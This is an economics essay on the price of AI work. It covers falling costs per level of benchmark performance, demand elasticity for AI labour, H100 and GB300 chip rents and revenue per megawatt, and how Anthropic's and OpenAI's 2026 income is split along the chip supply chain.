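The price of a given level of AI performance is falling fast. Emberson and Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, found that the lowest price of reaching a given score on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games has fallen about 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, for example, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a set of doctoral-level science questions for 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question.

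The price of AI falls fastest when a level of performance is new. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate that it falls 66% a quarter at first and 32% a quarter two years later. They suggest that an AI company can briefly charge extra for something no competitor offers. If so, part of the early fall comes from shrinking profit margins, and the cost of running the model falls more slowly than its price.

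Better chips explain only a small part of the 13-fold fall. Epoch AI puts the annual gain in computing power per dollar at 1.49-fold. Dividing the fall by that gain leaves a factor of almost nine, which reflects better models and software and thinner margins.

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, found a slower fall, of 5 to 10 times a year, between April 2024 and November 2025. They multiplied the tokens each model used on a benchmark by the lowest available price, and kept only models that no earlier model had beaten on both price and score. For models with public weights, where competition keeps markups low, they removed the effect of cheaper hardware and attributed the remaining threefold annual fall to better algorithms.

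Estimates of the price decline based on price per token can be much higher. In 2025 Epoch AI found that prices fell by a factor of between 9 and 900 per year. Gundlach and colleagues attribute part of the difference to the extra tokens that newer models use for reasoning.

The same researchers found that the cost of running the best models on these benchmarks had risen 3- to 18-fold a year, as the models grew larger and wrote more before answering. About half of the improvement in scores on the science questions was associated with higher spending. However, Anthropic says that Fable 5.1 costs about 25% less than Fable 5 for typical work and up to 45% less for agents, according to *Claude Fable and Mythos trim the verbiage*.

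Falling prices partly answer Ord's concern. According to gu-log's *AI Inference Costs Drop 5-10x Every Year* (2026), Jean-Stanislas Denain of Epoch AI replied to him that the cost of a fixed level of performance falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. At those rates, the cost of work that is $700 an hour when a model first manages it would fall to an engineer's $120 within 9 to 13 months. At Emberson and Roodman's 13-fold rate, it would take about 8 months. AI work near the limit of what models can do may therefore be too expensive to sell when it first becomes possible, but probably only for a short time.

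These rates come from benchmarks, though, and Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless* points out that AI companies can tune their models to do well on popular ones. Real work also includes costs that do not fall with the price of tokens. In the example of the $60 task, a 13-fold fall in token prices cuts the cost of an attempt from $5 to 38 cents, but checking the result still costs $6. At 50% success, the cost of an AI work-hour falls 42% in a year, from $22 to about $13, while the price of the AI itself falls 92%.

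For routine work that a cheap model already does reliably, such as making simple charts, what matters is the price of a fixed level of performance. That price soon falls so low that an employer saves more by spending less time checking the work than by finding a cheaper model.

The price of the best model matters more for difficult and expensive work, and a high price may be worth paying. If a better model raises the chance of success from 30% to 60%, the employer can pay up to an extra $18 per attempt on a task that would cost $60 with a human, or $600 on a $2,000 task, which is 30% of the human cost in each case.

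## What AI work would sell for if there were much more of it

If AI increased the supply of some kind of skilled work tenfold, the price of an hour of that work would probably fall by more than half, and perhaps by 90% or more. Sellers' total income could rise or fall, depending on how much more work customers buy at the lower price. Chip owners already receive far less than a skilled worker would be paid for the same work. An H100, which may do about five hours of skilled work per hour, rented for $2.74 an hour in October 2026.

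### Value, price and the next hour

Suppose a fault in a company's software costs it $500, and an engineer who charges $100 an hour can fix it in an hour. The company pays $100 for a repair worth $500. It leaves alone smaller faults that would be worth $60 each to fix. If many more engineers offered their time, they would get the smaller jobs only by charging less than $60. The company would then pay that lower price for the $500 repair too.

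The market price of AI work is close to the value of the least valuable job that still gets done. When supply grows, customers also use AI for less valuable jobs, and the price falls for every hour sold.

### The $250,000 chip

Dwarkesh Patel's figure of over $250,000 a year for an H100 that can run a human-level software engineer is based on what employers pay engineers now. That is about $28.50 for every hour of the year. He put that at 15 times the spot price in July 2026, which implies a spot price of $1.90 an hour. It is about ten times October's spot price of $2.74.

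Patel expects chip rents to rise towards that level because the same chip brings in more revenue when it runs a better model, and chip production cannot grow fast enough to offset this. Readers of the Dwarkesh Podcast objected that he had treated value as price. One added that American engineers are expensive partly because of living costs and limits on immigration, neither of which applies to chips.

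Patel's figure would be about right for the first such chip, because one more engineer has no effect on wages. But the world had about 33 million H100-equivalents in mid-2026. If there are 30 million human software engineers and each H100-equivalent ran one AI engineer, the supply of engineers would more than double.

### How far the price falls

If the elasticity of demand, ε, is the same at every price, then

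new price ÷ old price = (new quantity ÷ old quantity)^(−1/ε)

Patel considers 10 million extra engineers. The table shows what happens to the price of an engineer's work, and to the total income from it, if they join 30 million others or if the supply grows tenfold. All figures are percentages of the original level:

| Elasticity | Price, 10 million more | Total income, 10 million more | Price, tenfold supply | Total income, tenfold supply |
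|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 56% | 75% | 1% | 10% |
| 1 | 75% | 100% | 10% | 100% |
| 3 | 91% | 121% | 46% | 464% |

Total income grows with supply only if the elasticity is above one. If a chip's rent fell in line with the price of the work, ten times the supply would cut Patel's $250,000 a year to $2,500, $25,000 or $116,000, depending on the elasticity. The lowest figure works out to 29 cents an hour, well below the $1.40 it costs to own and run an H100. The middle figure works out to $2.85 an hour, close to the actual rent in October.

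A tenfold supply of engineers would take 270 million chips, each running one AI engineer. The installed stock would reach that number in a little over two years if it kept growing 2.6-fold a year, although companies also need chips for other things. If AI engineers ran only on today's 33 million chips, each chip would still bring in $57,000 to $195,000 a year, at least twice what an H100 rents for now.

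Falling total income would not necessarily stop companies from adding chips. If a seller has a share s of the market and its rivals don't change their output, one more hour of work adds

price × (1 − s ÷ ε)

to its income. At an elasticity of 0.5, a company with a tenth of the market still gains 80% of the price from each extra hour, while the industry as a whole loses income. Each company therefore has a reason to keep expanding until the price is close to its costs, even though all of them together would earn more by holding back.

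### Estimates of the elasticity

*The own-wage elasticity of labor demand* (Lichter, Peichl and Siegloch, 2015) combined 1,334 estimates from 151 studies of how employers' demand for labour responds to wages. The estimates vary widely, but the elasticity is typically below one, meaning that a 1% fall in wages raises the amount of labour employers want by less than 1%. An earlier version of the analysis (Lichter et al., 2014) found that published estimates tend to be too high because of publication bias.

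If the same values applied to AI work, more of it would reduce sellers' total income. But these studies cover ordinary labour markets, where wages usually change by a few percent a year. At an elasticity of 0.5, the wage would have to fall 99% before employers used ten times as much labour. A fall that large is far outside the range these studies cover, and nobody knows how many uses companies would find for an engineer who costs $1 an hour.

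Computing has seen price falls of that size. Shulman told 80,000 Hours that doubling the amount of computing has historically raised the computer industry's revenue by about a fifth of a doubling. If revenue grows as quantity to the power b, the elasticity is

ε = 1 ÷ (1 − b)

With b at one fifth, the elasticity is 1.25. A tenfold increase in supply would cut the price to 16% of its old level, and Patel's chip would rent for about $40,000 a year. That elasticity probably overstates the effect of price alone on demand, since revenue also grew because customers became richer and companies invented new products. Shulman expects b to rise to one or more as AI learns to do more kinds of work, and at b = 1 extra supply would not lower the price.

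The elasticity can also fall as a market becomes saturated. Spending on computers grew to about 1% of GDP by 2000 as computing became cheaper, according to Epoch AI. That share then declined, even though computing kept getting cheaper. Epoch AI suggests that people had bought most of the devices they could use, since a second mobile phone adds little to the first.

Epoch AI expects this limit to stop applying if AI can replace human workers. Spending on computing hardware could then rise a hundredfold, from about 0.6% of GDP to the 60% that now goes to labour. But at 2.5-fold growth a year, chip output also grows about a hundredfold in five years, so buyers would then pay about as much per unit of computing power as they do now. They would pay more only if GDP also grew, which Epoch AI expects.

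The most direct evidence on AI prices comes from a sale. In July and August 2026, OpenAI offered large discounts on two new models, GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna, through the routing service OpenRouter. Terra's price was 60% lower for most of the period and customers used 5.6 times as many tokens, according to OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox*. Luna's was 90% lower and use rose 13.8-fold. Spending therefore rose to roughly 2.2 times its earlier level for Terra and 1.4 times for Luna, which implies elasticities of about 1.9 and 1.1. (The Jevons paradox in the title is the idea that using a resource more efficiently can increase total consumption of it.)

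These figures are probably too high for AI work as a whole, because customers can switch to a discounted model from others. About three quarters of the market share that Terra and Luna gained came from OpenAI's rivals. The rivals' token counts still rose slightly, so at least some of the extra use was new. Some of the increase was also unrelated to price, since customers used 38% more Terra and Luna tokens a day after the special discount ended than during it.

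### The lump-of-labour reply

Patel replies that the worry about 10 million extra engineers resembles the lump-of-labour fallacy, the mistaken belief that an economy has a fixed amount of work. Economists generally believe that skilled immigration does not lower wages in the long run, because a larger workforce can specialise and invent more. If AI workers had the same effect, their work would stay valuable. Patel cites no particular study, and he grants that the same might not hold for a change so large and fast.

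One of his readers answered that AI labour differs from immigration in this way. People take years to retrain and move into new work, but a company can copy an AI worker and give it a new job at once. This speed matters because businesses need time to build the offices, machines and products that make extra workers useful.

The money an AI worker earns goes to the companies that own the model and the chips, and customers keep the money it saves them. These companies and customers will spend or invest the money, though not necessarily on more software. This weakens another reader's objection that immigrants spend their wages and AI workers don't.

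The bigger difficulty is that the evidence on immigration is mostly about wages across a whole economy, and immigrants arrive with many different skills. Thirty million extra workers who could only write software would lower programmers' pay much more than a group of the same size with mixed skills.

Shulman's version of the reply avoids this difficulty by assuming AI that can do every job. He notes that when a country's population doubles, its output doubles or more once there are enough buildings and machines for everyone. Japan is rich even though it has many people and few natural resources per person. On this view, AI labour could become much more plentiful without its price falling if the supply of everything it works with grew too.

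### Tasks that AI cannot do

Shulman considers the Baumol argument, named after the economist William Baumol, the most important economic objection to his forecasts. When one part of the economy becomes much more productive, its products become cheap, and people spend a growing share of their income on whatever is still hard to produce. Farming used to be most of the economy and is now a small part of it because farmers became so productive. If AI makes software and analysis abundant but not nursing or building work, software and analysis could also shrink as a share of the economy.

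A Dwarkesh Podcast reader gave drug development as an example. AI might cut the time to design a drug to almost nothing, but the company must still test it on people. More design work is worth little while the trials take as long as before. The reader thought a chip might earn Patel's figure of $250,000 when AI first replaces programmers, and later only $50,000.

Shulman replies that many economists who make this argument assume AI will fail at some jobs people can do. Marketing and management are jobs that people learn, so AI that can learn any job could do them too. He expects people to do physical work under the direction of AI systems until there are enough robots. He looked for steps that no amount of labour could speed up, such as waiting for a crystal to grow, and found none that seemed likely to hold back the whole economy.

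He also argues that a bottleneck could not dominate the economy without enormous growth elsewhere. Suppose AI can't improve a sector that makes up 1% of the economy. For that sector to grow to 99% of spending, output in the rest of the economy might have to rise a thousandfold, and people would be at least a hundred times richer.

That may be a good argument for rapid growth, but it doesn't support a high price for AI work. In the example, the share of spending that goes to things AI can produce falls from 99% to 1%. If the economy is a hundred times larger, that 1% is worth about as much as the original 99%. Sellers would earn roughly the same total for a thousand times as much output, so the price of each unit would fall by about 99.9%, even if people became very rich.

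### What happened when programmers got AI

Programming shows how much a large increase in one kind of work is worth when other steps change less. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They compared each developer who started using an AI tool with one who had been similarly active a year earlier. Developers who used every generation of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, produced these amounts compared with no AI:

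| Stage | Output compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (finished versions) | 1.3 times |

Commits rose 180% and releases rose 30%, so each extra commit led to about a sixth as many releases as a commit did before. If releases kept their value, the value per unit of programming work fell as much as it would with an elasticity of demand of about 1.3.

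Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which people must check and combine the output of each stage before it reaches the next. If a stage receives A times as much material and people put in the same effort, its output grows by a factor of

(θ × A^ρ + 1 − θ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1) ÷ σ

Here θ measures how much the stage depends on the material it receives, and σ, the elasticity of substitution (not the elasticity of demand), measures how easily that material can replace human effort. The best fit to the autocomplete data is θ = 0.75 and σ = 0.25, which gives ρ = −3. With these values, even an unlimited supply of code would raise the next stage's output by only 59%, because people still have to organise it. After all five later stages, releases would rise by about 9%.

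Agents do better than this because they also help with later stages, such as preparing pull requests, so the limit should loosen as AI takes over more of the process. The model is also very simplified because it assumes people don't move their time to the stages that are short of it.

Customers may value the extra software even less than the number of releases suggests. New iPhone apps rose from 30,000–50,000 a month before spring 2025 to about 100,000 in April 2026. But total use of new apps from Apple's, Google's and Chrome's stores in their first three months did not rise. Many of the extra apps may be poor, or people may need more time to find them. The data also leave out software that companies write for themselves, where much of the benefit could be.

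*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one company. In June 2025 the company's technology chief set a target of doubling the number of pull requests per engineer within a year. Monthly pull requests per developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The increase due to AI was smaller, a factor of about 1.46, when developers were compared with colleagues in the same month and with their own earlier work.

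The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so the developers did not reach the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. But the number of changes per reviewer doubled, and the share of changes reviewed by a human fell from 89% to 68%. The share that developers later reversed did not rise. He et al. did not measure what the extra code was worth to the company.

The company's spending on Claude Code, its main AI tool, reached $856 per developer in April 2026. That is $37 for each extra pull request if AI caused the whole increase, or $61 using the 1.46 estimate. Before the target, a pull request cost about $900 in engineer time, at $120 an hour and 160 hours a month. The $900 overstates the value of a pull request because engineers also do other work, and the AI figures leave out the cost of review. Even so, the company paid the AI seller only about 4% to 7% as much per pull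 request as it had paid engineers.

### Competition between AI sellers

An engineer's wage sets the price of AI work only when no other company's AI can do the same job. Otherwise, the price depends on what competitors charge. Suppose a person charges $100 for a task and a rival company charges $5 for its AI to do it. A company whose model is no better can charge only about $5. If its model saves the customer $10 more in checking than the rival's does, it can charge up to $15.

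Prices in 2026 followed much the same pattern. OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80% and Terra by 20% three weeks after launching them, according to Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026). The company attributed the cuts to running the models more efficiently, but it also faced competition from cheap Chinese models whose weights anyone can download. In August it cut the price of the strongest version, Sol, by 20% for tokens read and 33% for tokens written, at least until November 21, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock announces reduced pricing for OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026). Anthropic sold its new Opus 5 at half the price of Fable 5, as Ars Technica's *OpenAI and Anthropic in price war as Chinese AI rivals gain ground* (2026) reported.

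But competition has not removed the premium for the best models. Open models cost about 90% less than comparable closed ones, according to *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* by Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis. Yet Nagle and Yue (2025) found that customers on OpenRouter used closed models for 80% of their tokens, at six times the price of open models on average. OpenRouter handles less than 1% of the market, but its customers can switch models unusually easily, so the premium may be at least as large elsewhere.

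Patel argues that expensive chips would increase this premium. Suppose one model takes an hour on an H100 to finish a task and a weaker one takes three. At $2 an hour, the better model saves $4 of chip time. At $20 an hour, it saves $40, and its owner can charge up to that much extra. Some of his readers doubt that the leading models are the most efficient, because smaller open models do many tasks well for much less money.

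### Scarce chips

Competition between AI companies lowers their margins, but it doesn't lower chip rents if the companies together want more chips than exist. The rent then depends on the least valuable use that still gets a chip. Suppose there are 100 chips, and each use needs one. If 80 uses are worth $20 an hour and 50 are worth $3, then 20 chips go to the $3 uses, and the rent for all 100 is about $3. If better models raise the number of $20 uses to 110, there are too few chips for them all, and the rent rises to about $20.

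This is how Patel's forecast could come true even though chips are cheap to rent today. But valuable uses would have to outnumber the available chips, and the supply of chips is growing 2.5-fold a year.

One of Patel's critics compared AI with Bitcoin mining, where the network pays out a fixed number of coins however many machines compete for them. This corresponds to an elasticity of one in the table above. New miners keep joining until the income per machine barely covers electricity, wear and the cost of capital. When a shortage of machines stopped miners from joining, the makers of the machines and chips earned much of the profit. The critic concluded that AI chips could stay expensive as long as factories, memory or power limit their number.

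Customers may also learn to do the same work with fewer chips. Better software and thinner margins have recently cut the price of a fixed level of AI performance almost ninefold a year, not counting gains from better chips. At that rate, they would offset a tenfold rise in chip rents in little more than a year. Patel expects such a rise to price out low-value uses such as AI-generated short videos, but a video like today's would soon cost no more than it does now.

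Patel acknowledges that people have often been wrong about scarcity. In 1980 the biologist Paul Ehrlich bet the economist Julian Simon that five metals would become more expensive over the next decade, and lost. Patel thinks chips are different because producers can't expand output as easily as mines can and buyers have fewer substitutes. He too expects computing to become cheap eventually, once robots can make chips from raw materials.

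The market in 2026 gave some support to both sides. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said in July that the company would still be short of capacity after spending $220 billion that year, according to *There's not enough AI*. Chip rents rose until October, but rents for the newest chips fell in November, while AI models were still improving.

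## What each chip earns today and who keeps the profit

If all of Anthropic's chips were H100s, each would have earned about $8 for every hour it spent serving customers in mid-2026. The average across all the company's computing, including research, was about $3.50 an hour. Shulman assumed $100 an hour. Of each dollar customers paid Anthropic, chip designers kept roughly 13 cents as margin, and about one cent paid for chip factories.

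### Revenue per megawatt

Shulman's argument is about the income from one chip, so revenue divided by computing power is a better test of it than total revenue. An AI company can increase its total revenue tenfold by renting ten times as many chips, but each chip then earns the same as before and takes just as long to pay for itself. Analysts usually measure computing power in megawatts, because companies rent data centre capacity by its power supply and often mix several makes of chip.

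In August 2026, Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis told Dwarkesh Patel (no relation) that Anthropic's revenue had reached as much as $50 million a year per megawatt. A megawatt cost the company $10–15 million a year. A megawatt runs about 714 H100s, so

$50 million ÷ 714 ÷ 8,760 hours ≈ $8 an hour

A megawatt can run only 480 GB300s, and each would earn about $12 an hour. But a GB300 has about 2.5 times the computing power of an H100, so that is $4.80 an hour per H100-equivalent. Revenue per megawatt can therefore rise just because newer chips do more computing with the same electricity.

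Eight dollars is a twelfth of Shulman's wage, and it probably buys more than one hour of work from the chip. If an H100 does five hours of skilled work per hour, the customer pays $1.60 for each hour of work, which is within the $1 to $10 that Epoch AI estimated for an hour of debugging with GPT-5. When the work is good enough to use, customers keep most of the difference between that price and a human wage.

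The $50 million covers only inference for customers, which Dylan Patel estimates is about 40% of the leading companies' computing. The rest goes to training and research. His $50 million figure is also rough, since elsewhere in the same conversation he put it at $30–40 million per megawatt, and at more than $60 million.

Anthropic's revenue and capacity provide a check on Dylan Patel's figure. *Anthropic's Mega Data Center Sprint ahead of its Mega-AI IPO* (Parekh, 2026) reports that the company had 1.4 gigawatts of capacity in 2025 and expects 5 in 2026. If these are year-end figures and capacity grew at a constant percentage rate, Anthropic had about 3.1 gigawatts in the middle of the third quarter of 2026. Revenue that quarter was $17 billion, or $68 billion annualized, which comes to $22 million per megawatt. If 40% of the capacity served customers, that part earned $55 million per megawatt,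 close to Patel's figure.

At $22 million per megawatt, an H100 brings in $3.50 an hour. At that rate, it would take about two years to cover the $61,000 cost of owning and running the chip for five years. It would take ten and a half months at $8 an hour, and less than four weeks at Shulman's $100 an hour.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI earn and spend

Anthropic published its accounts in autumn 2026, as it prepared to sell shares to the public. The table shows how quickly its income caught up with its spending on computing. Some entries are the difference between two published totals.

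| Quarter | Revenue | Spending on computing | Revenue per dollar of computing | Operating profit or loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third, 2025 | $1.4 billion | $2.1 billion | $0.67 | −$3.1 billion |
| First, 2026 | $4.7 billion | $3.4 billion | $1.40 | −$1.7 billion |
| Second, 2026 | $11.6 billion | $5.6 billion | $2.08 | +$1.0 billion |
| Third, 2026 | $17.0 billion | $9.9 billion | $1.71 | −$0.6 billion |

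The loss in the latest quarter includes a $2 billion noncash charge for matching employees' donations. Excluding that charge and pay in shares, Anthropic made a profit of $2.5 billion, or 15% of revenue, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3*. The company also reported a net loss of $104 billion for the first nine months of 2026, but $94 billion of that was an accounting entry, recorded because investors held notes that convert into shares and the notes rose in value with the company.

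Some of this revenue could disappear quickly. About 80% of sales in the first half of 2026 depended on how much customers used the models, and two customers reportedly supplied a fifth of the total, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Boasts $16B In H1 Sales Despite $80.7B Net Loss*. Anthropic estimates that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers who were breaking its terms of service. Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* suggests that these customers include AI companies training their own models on Claude's answers.

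Computing costs are much more certain. Anthropic has signed purchase commitments and leases worth $900.9 billion, nearly all for computing, and $70.7 billion of that is due in the year to September 2027, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude's Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). That $70.7 billion is slightly more than a year of Anthropic's revenue at the third quarter's pace. Tully (2026) examined $630 billion of the contracts in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* and found that Anthropic cannot cancel 70% of them by value.

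OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November 2026, roughly the same as two months earlier, The Wall Street Journal reported. In the third quarter it took in $10 billion and had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, according to The Next Web. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026. If a quarter of that spending fell in the third quarter, OpenAI took in about 80 cents for each dollar it spent on computing.

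Anthropic and OpenAI count sales through partners differently. If Amazon sells $100 of Claude use to one of its own customers and keeps $20, Anthropic records $100 of revenue and a $20 expense, whereas OpenAI would record $80 of revenue for the same sale. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* notes that Anthropic's method inflates its headline figures compared with its peers'. Partner fees and marketing together took 19% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026. Even if all of that were partner fees, Anthropic would still have earned about $1.40 per dollar of computing in the third quarter by OpenAI's method.

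The difference matters more for total revenue. In September, news outlets widely reported that OpenAI's revenue was $70 billion a year, and Axios later learned that this figure counted partner sales in full. Anthropic's annualised revenue was about $71 billion at the end of September, so the two companies had almost the same revenue when it was counted the same way.

### Tenfold revenue from three times the computing power

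Dwarkesh Patel noticed that Anthropic's revenue had been growing tenfold a year while the leading companies' computing power only tripled. Something else had to make up the difference, and there are three candidates:

revenue = C × u × k ÷ (1 − m)

C is the company's computing power, u is the share of it that serves customers, and k is the cost of each unit of computing power. The cost of serving customers is C × u × k. The margin, m, is the share of revenue left after paying that cost.

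If C triples and revenue rises tenfold, the other terms together must rise by a factor of 3.3. To supply that increase on its own, a margin that starts at 80% would have to reach 94%. If only the price of computing changes, it has to rise 3.3-fold, and customers have to accept the increase. Raising the share of computing that serves customers isn't enough if that share is already about half, as Dwarkesh Patel believes it is at OpenAI, because it would have to exceed 100%. He also expects AI companies to resist raising it, since they want the chips to train better models. He finds margins in the mid-90s hard to believe, so he concludes that continued tenfold revenue growth would make computing much more expensive.

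In Anthropic's case, margins did all of the work. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* compares the first halves of 2025 and 2026. Revenue rose 14-fold and spending on computing 3.8-fold. The share of that spending that went on serving paying customers fell from 44% to 27% at most. But each dollar of serving costs brought in $6.84 instead of $1.14, which raised the margin from 12% to 85%:

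3.8 × 0.61 × 6.0 ≈ 14

The 85% margin depends partly on accounting, because Anthropic runs all its computing as one pool and does not disclose how it divides the cost between serving customers and research. Some of the margin also came from ordering capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, at prices agreed before demand surged.

In the third quarter that advantage shrank. Anthropic bought $5 billion of computing, about half of its total, on short-term contracts at significantly higher prices than under its multi-year deals (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). It spent $4.3 billion more on computing than in the second quarter and took in $5.4 billion more revenue, or about $1.24 of extra revenue for each extra dollar spent on computing. Price cuts and discounts cost it another $600 million (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped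 in the third quarter*).

Anthropic's revenue growth slowed too. Its annualised revenue rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $47 billion in late May, about fivefold in five months. By October 31 it was $81 billion, only 1.7 times the May figure. Ehsan (2026), in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion Run*, explains that the company calculates the annualised figure by multiplying the last 28 days of usage fees by 13 and adding twelve months of subscriptions, so one strong month can raise it a lot. Revenue may still grow tenfold over 2026, but nearly all of the growth beyond that of computing power came before June. Since then, revenue has grown about 3.6-fold a year, roughly as fast as the company's capacity in megawatts.

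OpenAI does not fit the pattern. Its third-quarter revenue almost tripled from a year earlier, and its computing power had been growing about fourfold a year.

Dylan Patel's explanation for the slowdown in revenue is more favorable to the forecast. He thinks that since the summer both companies have given most of their new computing to research, because a better model is worth more to them than this year's sales. Anthropic says customers want more computing than it can supply, which is consistent with this. But Patel infers the shift from the slowdown itself, and weaker demand or stronger competition would also slow revenue.

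Another year of tenfold growth would bring Anthropic's revenue to about $1 trillion by the end of 2027. It expects to have 9.5 gigawatts by then, so each megawatt would have to earn $105 million, almost five times as much as now. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Narrows Revenue Gap With OpenAI Ahead of Its IPO* gives a revenue target of only $190–200 billion for 2028. With more than 15 gigawatts planned for that year, the target implies about $16 million per megawatt, less than today. That is hard to reconcile with chips that earn more each year, though a company about to sell shares may set a target it is sure to beat.

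### Token demand and supply

Token use could also indicate customers' demand for computing. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that token use was growing about tenfold a year, while the number of tokens the world's chips could produce with a given model was growing 3.4-fold. If both trends continued, the ratio of demand to supply would almost triple each year.

The demand estimate is based on how many tokens models process. Google was processing 1.2 billion a second, and the newsletter Exponential View put the world total at about 5 billion. Both figures had been growing about tenfold a year, and both include the text that models read. If models read eight tokens for every one they write, they were writing about 550 million a second worldwide. The Blackwell chips sold by the end of 2025 could have generated 20 billion a second at the same ratio, so there was no general shortage of chips.

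The comparison was much closer for agents. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in one month, and some Apple engineers may reportedly spend up to $300 a day on tokens. If all of the about 14 million software engineers who use AI daily used it that heavily, Epoch AI estimates that they would need between 200 million and 4 billion written tokens a second. It estimates that the same chips could write only 500 million a second with very long prompts, though they could write more by reusing text they have already processed.

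Epoch AI calls all of these proxies imperfect. Nobody outside the companies knows how many of the tokens come from small, cheap models. Prices also fell during the period, so some of the growth came from customers buying more because tokens cost less, whereas the supply estimate holds the model fixed. Companies served those tenfold increases on chips whose capacity grew 3.4-fold, so they must have used smaller models, better software or idle chips. Epoch AI's comparison leaves out these efficiency gains. The comparison is decent evidence that agents would strain the chip supply in 2026, as rents until October confirmed, but weak evidence that the gap will keep widening.

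### Chips that do other work

Most AI chips earn less than Anthropic's $50 million per megawatt because most don't run the best models. OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI labs at Google and Meta together probably used less than half of the world's working AI chips at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, Anthropic at least 1 million and xAI 600,000 to 700,000, out of 12 to 16 million worldwide.

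Meta owned more AI chips than OpenAI rented, but in mid-2025 it used about half of them to choose which posts and advertisements people see. About half of Google's computing goes to its cloud business, which rents it out or sells services that run on it. Other chips run smaller developers' models, generate images and video, or support work in biology and robotics.

For an investor deciding whether to buy one more chip, the earnings of these less profitable uses matter more than Anthropic's. Dylan Patel says almost anyone can rent a rack of GB300s, download the Kimi model, offer it through OpenRouter and take in more than the $10–15 million per megawatt that the rack costs. If he is right, an extra chip covers its cost even without a leading model, but perhaps not by much.

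The leading AI companies' share of computing power is rising. Dylan Patel estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic are taking about 30% of the computing power added in 2026 and will take 40% to 50% in 2027. He thinks they would have to pay $25–50 million per megawatt to outbid everyone else for 70% or more in 2028. Epoch AI calculates that if the two companies started with a fifth of the world's computing power and their computing power grew a third faster than the total, they would have about 80% within five years. After that, they could expand only as fast as the industry makes chips.

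### Where a customer's dollar goes

In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent $1.03 for every dollar it received. Computing took 58 cents, the donation charge 12 cents, and partner fees, marketing, staff and everything else 33 cents.

The 58 cents can be split with the cost of the GB300s that IREN is installing for Microsoft. This assumes that Anthropic's suppliers have the same costs and earn an 8% return:

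| What the 58 cents pays for | Cents (rounded) |
|---|---|
| Electricity, repairs and staff at the data centre | 10 |
| Return to lenders and owners | 10 |
| Data centre building and power equipment | 13 |
| Rest of the server and the network | 8 |
| Chip designer's margin | 13 |
| Memory makers | 3 |
| TSMC and suppliers of other chip parts | 2 |

The designer's 13 cents reflects the average 2025 margin of 73% on the price of a chip. Nvidia doesn't get all of the 13 cents, because Anthropic also uses chips from Google and Amazon. The amounts for TSMC and the memory makers are sales, not profits, and these companies must use that money to pay for materials, wages and factories.

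Dwarkesh Patel estimated the cost of those factories by having an AI model analyze SemiAnalysis' data on chipmaking equipment. By that estimate, $3–4 billion of tools can produce the chips for one gigawatt of computing every year. Including the building, he put the total at $6 billion. Over five years such a factory would equip five gigawatts, so the cost is $1.2 billion per gigawatt, or about $2,500 per GB300. That is one cent of each dollar the customer pays, and toolmakers, including ASML, get a little over half of it.

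He concluded that $6 billion of factory spending leads to more than $1 trillion of AI revenue within five years. This assumes that each gigawatt earns $100 billion a year, which is twice the $50 billion that Dylan Patel gave for Anthropic's inference and more than four times the average for all its computing. At that average, the revenue would be about $330 billion. The five gigawatts would also need about $220 billion of servers and buildings. Even so, factories are a tiny part of the cost of AI work, and AI companies could pay far more for them without raising their own prices much.

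The profit has shifted between companies before. In 2025 chip designers and their suppliers made large profits while OpenAI and Anthropic sold their services at a loss. By mid-2026 Anthropic had a wide margin on inference, and then SpaceX took part of it. Lenders want to see a signed contract before construction, so most cloud companies agree to a modest rent years ahead. SpaceX built before it had a customer and could charge $25–40 million per megawatt per year for chips that were ready to use. At the upper end, it would recover the roughly $44 million cost of a megawatt in little more than a year.

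Dylan Patel says that further down the chain, memory makers have raised their prices quickly while TSMC has raised its prices slowly, and that TSMC now captures much less of the value than memory makers do. ASML seems to restrain its prices even more. Patel thinks that anyone able to buy one of its EUV machines for $400 million could wait and resell it for over $1 billion.

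## How chipmakers decide whether to build more factories

TSMC plans to spend $60–64 billion on factories and equipment in 2026, about 50% more than in 2025. Customers want far more chips than it can make, yet this spending is only about a third of its revenue, the same share as in the two previous years. Risk explains much of this restraint. A chipmaker pays for a factory years before selling any chips from it, and gets little of the money back if the boom ends. It therefore needs a much faster payback than someone who buys a finished chip.

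### The payback a new factory needs

Suppose a factory earns a steady income while the AI boom lasts and nothing afterwards. Its owner wants a return of 10% a year, and the boom has a 30% chance of ending each year. Both rates reduce what future income is worth today, so the owner adds them together. A finished factory is worth its price if it can earn that price back within

1 ÷ (0.10 + 0.30) = 2.5 years

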